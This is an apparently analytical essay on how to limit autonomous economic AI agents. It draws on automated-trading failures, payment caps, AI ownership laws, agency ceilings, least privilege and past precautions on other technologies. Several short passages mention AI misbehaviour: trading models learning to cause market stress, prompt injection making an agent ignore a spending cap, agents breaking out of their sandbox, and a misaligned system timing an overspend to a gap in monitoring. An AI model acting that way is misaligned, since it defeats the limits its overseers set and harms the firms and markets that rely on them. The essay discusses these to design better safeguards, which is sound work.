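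The algorithm did have a limit. It aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second stretch these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Meanwhile, standing orders to buy shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. A limit tied to those orders, rather than to volume, would have slowed the algorithm down.

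At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused futures trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to rise, although the algorithm went on selling until 2:51. CME Group, which owns the exchange, pointed out in testimony that futures stopped falling at the pause while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. The company has an interest in praising its safeguard, but the regulators' staff also found that the pause had relieved the selling pressure.

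Other safeguards made things worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so people could check what was happening. Each pause was sensible by itself, but together they left hundreds of stocks without buyers. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, including some at a penny a share and others at $100,000. Firms that programmed their purchasing agents to stop at the first sign of trouble could do similar damage to their suppliers, who would lose many customers at once.

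### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers had moved the code that told the function when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function since. The new software reused the old function's switch, so customers' orders turned the function back on. The server responded to 212 orders by sending out millions, which led to 4 million trades and about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

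Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Staff had to watch a screen that did not show the limits and lagged in heavy trading. The positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second. Knight lost roughly 7% of the position it built up, and at that rate the loss on $2 million would have been about $140,000. Its systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

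### The market access rule

Federal rules already required an automatic stop. The SEC proposed Rule 15c3-5 in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, and adopted it that November. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to every broker with direct access to an exchange, including brokers that let customers use their connection. They must have controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would take a customer or the broker itself above a pre-set total. The chief executive must certify the controls every year.

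Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC found that Knight's reviews mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody had asked what would happen if the software that sent orders malfunctioned. A firm could make the same mistake by checking that its agent's spending cap works but never asking what the agent could do without spending.

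The market access rule is fairly cheap. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), a review by the government's audit office (GAO), reports that the SEC expected the rule to cost 1,375 brokers a total of about $113 million a year. The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) estimates about $46 million a year for 500 brokers, or $92,000 each. At $46 million a year, the rule would appear to pay for itself if it prevented one loss the size of Knight's every ten years.

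This comparison is too simple, because part of Knight's loss was a gain to traders who got better prices than they otherwise would have. The loss to society was therefore smaller than $460 million, though a larger error could have brought down other firms too. The SEC's estimate also covers only staff time, hardware and software, so it omits any useful trades that the controls delay or block. Errors stopped by a control seldom leave a public record, so the benefit is hard to measure. Even so, the controls cost so little that they would be worthwhile even if they prevented only very small losses.

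### Trading halts

Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone at once. Under the current American rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% trigger halted trading on four days in March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to calm the market without causing harm.

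The group consisted of exchanges, the industry's own regulator and large trading firms. Nobody can observe what those four days would have been like without halts. The index closed more than 7% down on three of them, so the halts didn't prevent large losses, and they shouldn't have if the bad news justified lower prices. A halt gives people time to correct an error or recover from a panic, but it can't reverse a real loss of value.

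A known trigger may even draw the price towards it, because traders hurry to sell before trading halts. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect" and reports data that support it. In the model, volatility rises sharply near the trigger, and the halt can make investors better or worse off overall. By contrast, *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found that trading slowed as prices approached the threshold.

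Trading halts have a less encouraging record outside March 2020. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that halts on 4 and 7 January 2016 made the Chinese market more volatile. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted 327 exchange-traded products a total of 1,278 times. An SEC study, reported in The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, found that trading rules and opening procedures had made the volatility worse. A rule that froze agents' wallets whenever withdrawals passed a published level would carry a similar risk, because every agent would have a reason to withdraw before the freeze.

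### Trading models that profit from stress

Knight's software malfunctioned, and the algorithm in the Flash Crash followed its instructions too literally. The Bank of England warned of a different risk in 2025, according to Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. It said trading models could learn that they earn more when markets are under stress, and might then act to cause such stress without their managers intending it or knowing about it.

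This warning is hypothetical. If it came true, limits on a firm's own losses would do little, because the firm would be making money while others lost it. A limit on the size of its positions would still apply, but might be too high. In the Flash Crash, the fund had sold only about $1.9 billion of futures when the pause came, and by then the market as a whole had briefly lost around $1 trillion in value. A position that is harmless on a normal day can move prices a long way when 99% of the standing orders to buy have gone. Position limits would therefore protect the market better if they tightened automatically as buyers withdrew.

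Better Markets also argues that circuit breakers and emergency lending work over minutes, hours or days, while agents act in milliseconds. This is too pessimistic about automatic circuit breakers, since the futures exchange's needed only five seconds. The argument is stronger for decisions that people have to make. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023, and agents that manage companies' cash could withdraw as much in seconds. A spending cap might not apply, because moving deposits to another bank isn't spending.

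### Caps on agents' payments

AI agents that buy things have a much shorter record. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to do. These help to settle disputes, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains why they may not stop an unwanted purchase. A user might tell an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent may still have an access token, approved weeks earlier, that lets it check out. The shop accepts the order because the token is valid, while the instruction not to buy stays inside the AI provider's system. To prevent the purchase, the shop or payment service would have to receive the task's limits and check them before acting.

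A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would require some agents to keep real-time records and would have a federal agency identify or develop standards for verifying their authority. Better records would make it easier to say who should pay for the shirt, but they would help much less with a loss that nobody can repay.

Other systems limit how much an agent can spend. x402 is an open standard that lets software pay for a web service when requesting it. In August 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced x402 wallets that give agents a balance in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar). According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026), users could at first only claim a wallet name, and the spending controls apply to single payments rather than to sequences of them.

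Walmart announced Agent Profiles in October, for launch in November. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that customers can use the profiles to set a spending cap or require approval before an agent completes a purchase. Cross adds that FIS, a payments processor, recommends giving agents virtual cards with spending limits, lists of permitted merchants and expiry dates. Caps are most reliable when the payment system enforces them, because a malicious web page can cause an agent to ignore a cap in its instructions but can't raise the limit on a card.

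A cap on each payment leaves the total open. The most that a group of agents can spend is

exposure = cap per payment × payments per agent × number of agents.

If 1,000 agents each make 50 payments a day, with each payment capped at $100, exposure is $5 million a day, or $35 million if nobody notices for a week. If 50 is only the usual number of payments and not a limit, exposure keeps growing until somebody intervenes. Knight Capital had the same problem on a larger scale, since it checked the price of individual orders but had no automatic limit on their total.

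| Limits in force | Most that 1,000 agents can spend in a day |
|---|---|
| $100 per payment, at most 50 payments each | $5 million |
| The same, plus $500 per agent | $500,000 |
| The same, plus $100,000 for all agents together | $100,000 |

A total cap works only if one system counts every payment. An agent with wallets from five providers can spend five times the cap that each of them sets. The market access rule avoids this by placing the control at the broker, which has to check every order a customer sends through it. An operator could likewise send all its agents' payments through one account, but that wouldn't limit the combined spending of thousands of operators. A shared cap can also block legitimate payments. One faulty agent could use up the $100,000 by mid-morning and leave the other 999 unable to pay for anything, including urgent security updates.

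These caps are well suited to guarding against theft and mistaken orders. They could help prevent a market collapse if they applied across many firms. They would do little against a misaligned system that takes what it needs without paying.

### Laws that deny AI systems ownership

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws saying that an AI system can't be a legal person. Tony Rost, who directs the organisation The Harder Problem, counts at least nine American states that have passed or considered laws on AI personhood, consciousness or moral status in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Bills in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri were pending in mid-2026.

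As introduced, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI systems the legal capacity to own, control or hold title to property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI system generates or manages would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. The bill would also bar AI systems from serving as company directors or managers, and would make their owners or users responsible for the harm the systems cause.

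The sponsors' stated reasons have little to do with catastrophe. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Ohio's sponsor appealed to the belief that humans are made in God's image. Utah's sponsor reportedly wanted to stop people from "weaponizing" personhood, and Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. Washington's sponsor was reacting to a local vote that gave a river legal rights, and his bill lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects.

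The Ohio clause makes sense as a way to keep companies liable, but it does very little to limit the resources that AI systems control. It attributes assets "managed" by an AI system to a person, so it assumes that AI systems will go on managing them. The firm in the earlier examples could still put $5 million in a wallet and give its agent the keys, as long as the money legally belonged to the firm. The clause also wouldn't close the loophole of a company that holds property for an AI system, because the human directors could follow the system's advice on every decision. If only an agent had the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet, a court could declare a person to be the owner, but the ruling wouldn't give that person access to the money.

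A law limiting what AI systems may own would hinder a system that acted lawfully and openly more than one that lied about its identity or paid someone to act as owner. The lawful system would need a person's cooperation to sign a lease or enforce a contract, which may slow the growth of an independent AI business.

The laws cost businesses almost nothing now, since firms can use agents as before. The losses could be much larger later if ownership turned out to make AI systems safer. None of the laws or bills Rost describes has an expiry date. Rost recommends requiring legislatures to renew them after, say, ten years, or to review them if a scientific body finds that the evidence has changed. An expiry date would also suit people who support a ban for its option value. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law in a case that was pending when Rost wrote.

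### Ceilings on agency

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes limiting how independently a system acts instead of what it owns. It defines agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how far it operates without supervision and how persistently it pursues a goal. Regulators could set lower ceilings on agency for sensitive uses and an absolute ceiling for all systems. Boddy and Joseph defend the absolute ceiling by arguing that even a small probability of catastrophic harm from runaway agents is intolerable.

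Boddy and Joseph would measure agency inside the model. Researchers would train a probe, a simple statistical model, to read each of the three traits from the AI's internal activity. A second probe would find a direction in that activity that raises or lowers the trait, and software would push the activity along it until the first probe gave the permitted score. Boddy and Joseph say the method still needs empirical testing. The software might learn to lower the score without making the system any less persistent. Anyone able to download and alter a model's weights could also easily remove the ceiling.

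Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, suggests a simpler measure, the number of actions an agent may take before a person has to intervene. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a maximum sequence length and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Regulators would allow sequences of T actions once there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carried a very low risk.

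The evidence would be hard to collect. An agent with 20 possible actions can produce about 10 trillion different ten-step sequences, and every further step multiplies that number by 20. Ten million tests would cover only one ten-step sequence in a million. Regulators would have to assume that the untested sequences resembled the tested ones, which might well be false for a misaligned agent.

Osogami admits that malicious operators could evade the rule, and that there is no solution yet for agents whose actions combine by chance. This happened in part during the Flash Crash, when the fund's algorithm and the high-frequency traders' systems drove prices down together without any plan. The rule would also allow a very large payment as a single action unless the list of permitted actions limited payment amounts.

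A ceiling on actions burdens some tasks more than others. An agent that needs 1,000 actions and has a ceiling of 50 must stop for a person 19 times before it finishes. If each stop takes ten minutes, that adds up to a little over three hours of staff time, which is bearable for a major project but not for routine purchases. Software that makes thousands of trades a minute could hardly operate. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of AI autonomy.

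Ceilings on agency target catastrophes more directly than payment caps do, because they would restrict even a system that never spent anything. They are also the least tested of these limits.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is a long-standing rule in computer security that gives a program only the access it needs. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make it the first of ten principles for managing agents in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In their version, an agent's permissions depend on its current task. An agent that books travel would have access to the travel budget and booking sites only while it makes the booking, and would need explicit approval for anything else.

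Responsibility for enforcing limits is divided. Developers build checks that run before an agent uses a tool, the businesses that deploy agents decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud companies provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks. Isolation has to cover both files and networks, because a hijacked agent can use an open network to send out private data, or use access to system files to escape its network restrictions.

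Official guidance in Singapore and China already recommends least privilege for agents, but Bengio and colleagues note that it is "not yet an enforceable regulation". Developers can't enforce it alone either, because anyone can install OpenClaw, the open-source agent framework, on an ordinary computer and run it with all the user's permissions. Huawei's cloud division warns its customers against granting permissions with a single click to save time.

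Least privilege covers more kinds of resources than a spending cap, including passwords, computing power and network connections, so it is more relevant to incidents like the UK test in which an AI model attacked a real software project through an internet connection it had been given. It offers less protection against an agent that can break out of its environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It also sets no absolute limit, so it would allow an agent that manages a bank's reserves to have access to the billions of dollars its job requires.

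The main drawbacks of limits are the work of defining permissions and the delays when a task takes an unexpected turn. If a flight is cancelled at midnight and an AI travel agent's permissions don't cover hotels, the traveller may have to wait until someone wakes up to approve a booking. People tired of such delays tend to grant broad permissions in advance, which defeats the purpose of having limits.

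### Combining limits

No single limit does well on every count.

| Limit | Does it reach the catastrophic case? | How it fails | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access controls | Partly: they stop one firm's runaway orders | Nobody links the threshold to an automatic stop | About $46 million a year in the US |
| Trading halts | Yes, for a market crash caused by panic or error | Selling may speed up near the trigger | Delayed trades and less accurate prices |
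| Cap per payment | No | Many small payments add up | Some missed purchases |
| Cap on total spending | Partly, if it covers many firms | Nobody sees all the wallets | One agent can block the others |
| Ban on ownership | Only if the system needs legal title | A person or company holds the assets | Little now, perhaps more later |
| Ceiling on agency | Possibly, but untested | Evasion or poor measurement | Frequent interruptions |
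| Least privilege | Partly | Broad permissions or a break-out | Set-up work and stalled tasks |

Several limits help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a firm has three limits, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if the same administrator password controls all three, and the agent or a thief obtains it one time in 50, they fail together at least 20 times as often. The firm would then gain more from having an outside party, such as its bank, control one of the limits than from adding a fourth limit that it controls itself.

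Knight had a price check on its orders, a position limit, a monitoring screen and 97 warning emails. The price check did not apply to those 212 orders, and each of the other three depended on an employee noticing the problem and stopping the software by hand.

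## How autonomous economic systems compare with other technologies

The record of automated trading is a good guide to frequent errors, but the argument for precautionary limits mostly concerns disasters that have never happened. Scientists and regulators have already had to decide whether to limit other technologies that raised fears of enormous harm with a low or unknown probability: recombinant DNA, genetically modified crops, nuclear power, particle colliders and mirror-image bacteria. The limits people chose ranged from none to a complete ban.

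### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and Pollack wanted Berg to use a virus that did not grow in a gut bacterium.

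By 1974 biologists could copy DNA from almost any organism, and the worry had spread to harmless microbes in general. Berg and Singer recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists feared new genes might make these microbes resistant to antibiotics, or able to produce toxins or cause cancer. Nobody could say how likely this was. In July 1974 Berg and other American scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments voluntarily, and laboratories around the world did. The following February about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched containment to the expected danger. The strictest containment involved air locks, changes of clothing and showers, and some experiments were still put off. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in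 1976 and relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s.

The precaution delayed the research by only two or three years at most, according to an estimate by LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee. His estimate appears in the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time. The precaution proved largely unnecessary. Berg wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without incident, and that nobody had documented a hazard to public health. Walters still considers the caution prudent, because in 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the harm.

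The NIH's 1976 guidelines had two faults that matter for agents. Fredrickson thought they limited experiments so severely that they "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks." They also lacked a clear procedure for changing them, so proposals to relax them could look like violations, and the NIH's committee struggled for two and a half years to revise them. AI developers replace their models several times in that period, so a rule for agents that took as long to revise would mostly govern systems no longer in use.

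### Crops and reactors

Plant breeders later used the same techniques on crops. Opponents feared that modified plants would harm the people who ate them, or spread their genes into wild plants and permanently damage ecosystems, but they could not reliably estimate the probability of either. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and many of its members still ban farmers from growing them. Sunstein points out that such strict regulation may deprive very poor people of a cheap source of food.

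The limits were also inconsistent. According to Berg, countries that keep modified plants and animals out of their food supply don't ban drugs made with the same techniques. Berg and Singer complained that regulators demanded more of a plant with a precisely known genetic change than of a conventionally bred plant that probably had unknown changes. A rule for agents could repeat this mistake if it applied to anything built on a language model. An agent that orders stationery would then face stricter limits than an older trading algorithm that manages billions of dollars.

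Nuclear regulators, by contrast, quantify the risk of a meltdown that releases radioactive material over a large area. Engineers estimate its probability with an event tree, which starts with a fault such as a broken pipe and follows what happens if each safety system fails in turn. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling fails one time in 100 and the containment building fails one time in ten, the expected rate is one large release in a million years.

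The American reactor study of 1975 put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Since then, five power reactors have had major meltdowns, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the actual rate is about 1 in 4,000. The comparison is rough, because the study covered only two American designs. But people can easily underestimate how often safety systems fail together, as they did at Fukushima, where a single tsunami disabled most of the backup generators.

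In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that, for people living near a nuclear plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million. This added to the cost of reactors but allowed them to run. Some governments went further. Germany, for example, closed its last reactors in 2023. Closing reactors early usually means burning more coal and gas in the meantime, and pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl.

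### Two examples that aged badly

The philosopher Jon Elster used nuclear power in 1983 as an example of when to follow the worst-case rule, and Gardiner later used genetically modified crops. Sunstein now thinks both examples "look badly out of date." He takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular problems, though he thinks the general ideas still matter.

Past limits on other technologies may look mistaken now because the danger was smaller than people feared or because the limits had greater drawbacks than they expected. A record without disasters is weaker evidence that the danger was small than it seems. If the world's modified crops count as one test a year, 30 years without an ecological collapse rule out only yearly probabilities above about 10%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. Biologists' discovery that genes also move between species in nature is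 better evidence because it concerns how the harm was expected to happen.

The losses from these limits are easier to establish. Rawls's second condition for using the worst-case rule is that the chooser cares little about what the limit gives up. That was doubtful for cheap food and low-pollution electricity. Sunstein's remark is therefore a reason to check the condition carefully. It doesn't refute the worst-case rule where the condition holds, or show that the feared events were impossible.

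Elster also underestimated the alternatives to reactors, writing that the doubts about sun, wind and water power were too great for them to be more than "interesting side options." Solar and wind power have since become cheap, which lowers the cost of doing without reactors. He therefore overestimated what society would lose by giving up reactors as a precaution, though overlooking deaths from coal leads to the opposite error. Estimates of what society would lose by limiting agents could also be too high or too low.

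### Particle colliders

Before large colliders opened near New York in 2000 and near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that they might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert whatever they touched into more strangelets. Physicists who reviewed the danger replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years. According to a review for the Geneva collider, the collisions that had already occurred naturally on earth were equivalent to about 100,000 of its experimental programmes.

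The earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because nobody would be here to consider it if the earth had been destroyed. Physicists therefore also pointed to the survival of the moon and of dense stars. This reasoning gives an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, not an estimate. The bound depends on the physics being correct, so errors in the argument may account for most of the remaining risk.

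The physicists adopted no limit beyond the reviews, which took little more than their time. Both colliders ran without harm, but this hardly helps to decide between Posner and the physicists, because disaster was also very unlikely under Posner's figure of 1 in 10 million. The case for running the colliders still depends on the cosmic-ray evidence.

### Mirror life

Mirror life is the newest case, and the only one in which the feared thing doesn't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and known organisms overwhelmingly use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), it might escape immune systems and natural predators, which have evolved to recognise ordinary bacteria, and most antibiotics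 would not work against it. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species.

WHO calls catastrophic harm from mirror organisms plausible but gives no probability. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned against creating these organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. A German government committee on biological safety examined the scientists' analysis and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

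In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that mirror bacteria would compete very poorly with natural ones. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports the opposing view that they could live on nutrients without handedness and would benefit from having no predators. Scientists can partly settle this without making a mirror organism, for example by testing whether immune cells recognise mirror molecules. Computer simulations already suggest that few antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but the evidence on immunity is less certain.

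Limits on research to create mirror bacteria are so far mostly voluntary. A team writing for Think Global Health knew of no research still pursuing that goal. Ireland reports that several American funders have refused to support such work and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. But in February 2026 a biosecurity expert was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet put one in place.

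A ban on mirror cells seems to sacrifice very little. Two American grants for mirror cells in 2019 totaled nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, and WHO expects chemists to be able to make enough mirror molecules for medicine without a living organism. If a ban cost $4 million a year and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the ban would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 2.5 million. Grants are a poor measure of what research is worth, but even if the ban cost a thousand times as much, a reduction of more than 1 in 2,500 would justify it.

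Deciding where the ban should begin is harder. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) describes two useful lines of research, on mirror molecules and on synthetic cells, that could together make mirror life possible. The dispute centres on the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to build proteins. It could make drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer.

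It is too early to judge the decision. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts the creation of mirror life 10 to 30 years away. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warns in *Mirror Life* that continued progress could make creating it cheaper and allow a wider range of people to try.

### Judging a precaution afterwards

Apart from the meltdowns, none of these disasters has happened, but that alone is a poor reason to call the precautions mistakes. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, a limit that guards against it will look needless in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the event would not have happened anyway.

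Suppose a society adopts 50 such limits. Each costs $1 billion and completely prevents a different catastrophe that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring and would cost $10 trillion. Together the limits cost $50 billion and prevent an expected loss of $500 billion, so adopting them is clearly right. But there is a 95% chance that none of the catastrophes would have occurred anyway, and a historian would then see 50 expensive false alarms. Even if one of the limits did prevent a catastrophe, the historian might not be able to tell which.

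Anyone can use this reasoning to defend a useless precaution. A fairer test is whether a limit's expected benefits justified its burdens on the evidence available at the time, and whether people changed it as they learned more. The Asilomar guidelines do well on the first part of this test and less well on the second, because they stayed strict longer than necessary. Europe's limits on crops do worse, because many remain in force after decades of experience elsewhere.

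We learn most about a limit in hindsight when somebody has gone without it. American farmers have grown genetically modified crops since the 1990s, so Europeans can see much of what they avoided. Biologists learned that the early rules had been too strict by relaxing them. If 300 million experiments count as independent tests, a record without disasters rules out disaster rates above about 1 in 100 million per experiment. Firms that give their agents different caps could allow a similar comparison of theft and mistaken orders. There would be no comparison group for a misaligned system that people could no longer remove, or for an escaped mirror bacterium, because both would also harm people who had been careful.

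### What is different about autonomous economic systems

The table compares the five cases with autonomous economic systems on the features that most affect whether a limit is worthwhile.

| | Does the hazard adapt to limits? | Does it copy itself? | Do smaller failures come first? | Can people grade and reverse the limit? | Who gains from breaking it? | What does the limit give up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
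| Recombinant DNA | Only by evolution | Yes | Probably, in laboratories | Yes, by level of containment | Researchers racing for results | Two or three years of progress |
| Modified crops | Only by evolution | Yes | Partly | Yes, crop by crop | Farmers and seed companies | Cheaper food |
| Nuclear power | No | No | Yes, in pumps, valves and pipes | Safety standards yes, closures hardly | Operators who save on safety | Electricity with little pollution |
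| Colliders | No | Strangelets might | No | Yes, by energy | Almost nobody | Discoveries in physics |
| Mirror life | Only by evolution | Yes | Perhaps not | A ban yes, a release no | A drug company or an attacker | Very little, as far as anyone knows |
| Autonomous economic systems | Possibly, and on purpose | Yes, with computing power | Yes for errors, less so for misaligned systems | Yes, often within a day | Almost any competing firm | Little for a cap, a lot for a ban |

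The strongest argument for precaution from this comparison is that limits on spending and access are easy to adjust. A firm can cut its agent's spending cap from $50,000 to $5,000 one day and restore it the next, whereas an electricity company can't restart a dismantled reactor. A mistaken cap therefore loses the firm only a few days of business. A cap also avoids the problem Fredrickson described, because agents keep working under it and people keep learning how agents fail.

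Ordinary failures are also frequent enough to measure. Firms could draw up an event tree for runaway purchases by recording how often an agent places a wrong order, how often the cap fails to stop it and how often the bank misses it. This method fails for a misaligned system that understands its limits. Such a system might wait until the bank's monitoring was switched off before exceeding its cap, whereas a pipe in a nuclear plant can't time its break to coincide with a gap in containment. Multiplying the failure rates of the cap and the monitoring would then badly understate the risk, because the failures wouldn't be independent. Insects can evolve resistance to modified crops, but unlike a misaligned system, they can't plan in advance how to get past a limit.

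Self-replication is a danger in all the biological cases, and software can spread much faster than bacteria. But software is easier to remove in one respect, because every copy of an agent needs a computer, which its owner can usually turn off, while nobody could shut down a mirror bacterium in the soil this way.

Other differences weaken the case for precaution. The scientists at Asilomar acted before their techniques were in wide use. Berg thinks the agreement succeeded partly because it was reached before determined opposition formed, and he doubts the same approach would work for disputes where people have money at stake. Autonomous economic systems have long been in wide use, and people already have money at stake in them.

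Autonomous economic systems are also hard to separate from ordinary software. Programs that reorder supermarket stock or renew subscriptions spend money without a person approving each step. Mirror life is easier to identify because an organism must replicate and be built from mirror molecules to qualify, though people disagree about the steps that lead to it. A single legal category for agents would cover both harmless programs and dangerous ones.

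The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) treats synthetic cells as a continuum and recommends oversight in proportion to what each one can do. Regulators would first ask whether a cell contains genetic material and whether it can replicate, then consider where people will use it and how long it will persist. For an autonomous economic agent, they might similarly ask whether it can keep money after its task ends and whether it can start copies of itself. Most purchasing software could do neither and would need few limits.

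Rules on recombinant DNA were easier to enforce because scientists depended on public money. When Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried the technique on two patients without permission in 1980, the NIH penalised his existing grants and made it harder to win new ones. No single funder has that power over agents. Payment networks and cloud companies come closest, but an agent can avoid payment networks by using cryptocurrency and cloud companies by running on its owner's computer.

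A firm that ignores a cap can also win business from its rivals, and the number of firms makes complete compliance unlikely. If each of 150 laboratories has an independent 99% chance of observing a pause, there is a 22% chance that all of them will. If 1,000 firms each have the same chance of observing a cap, the chance that all of them will is about 1 in 23,000. How much incomplete compliance matters depends on the disaster. One laboratory might be enough to release mirror bacteria, and one firm to let a dangerous agent escape, but a cap that most large firms observed could still prevent a market collapse.

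Commercial pressure may eventually affect mirror life too. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, the synthetic biologist John Glass imagines a drug company that promises to build mirror organisms and keep them safely contained. For now, however, nobody has mirror life and few people want it, so a ban would take little away. A ban on autonomous economic systems would take away tools that businesses already use, so justifying it would require much better evidence of danger. The firm's spending cap is closer to the mirror-life case because it requires giving up very little.
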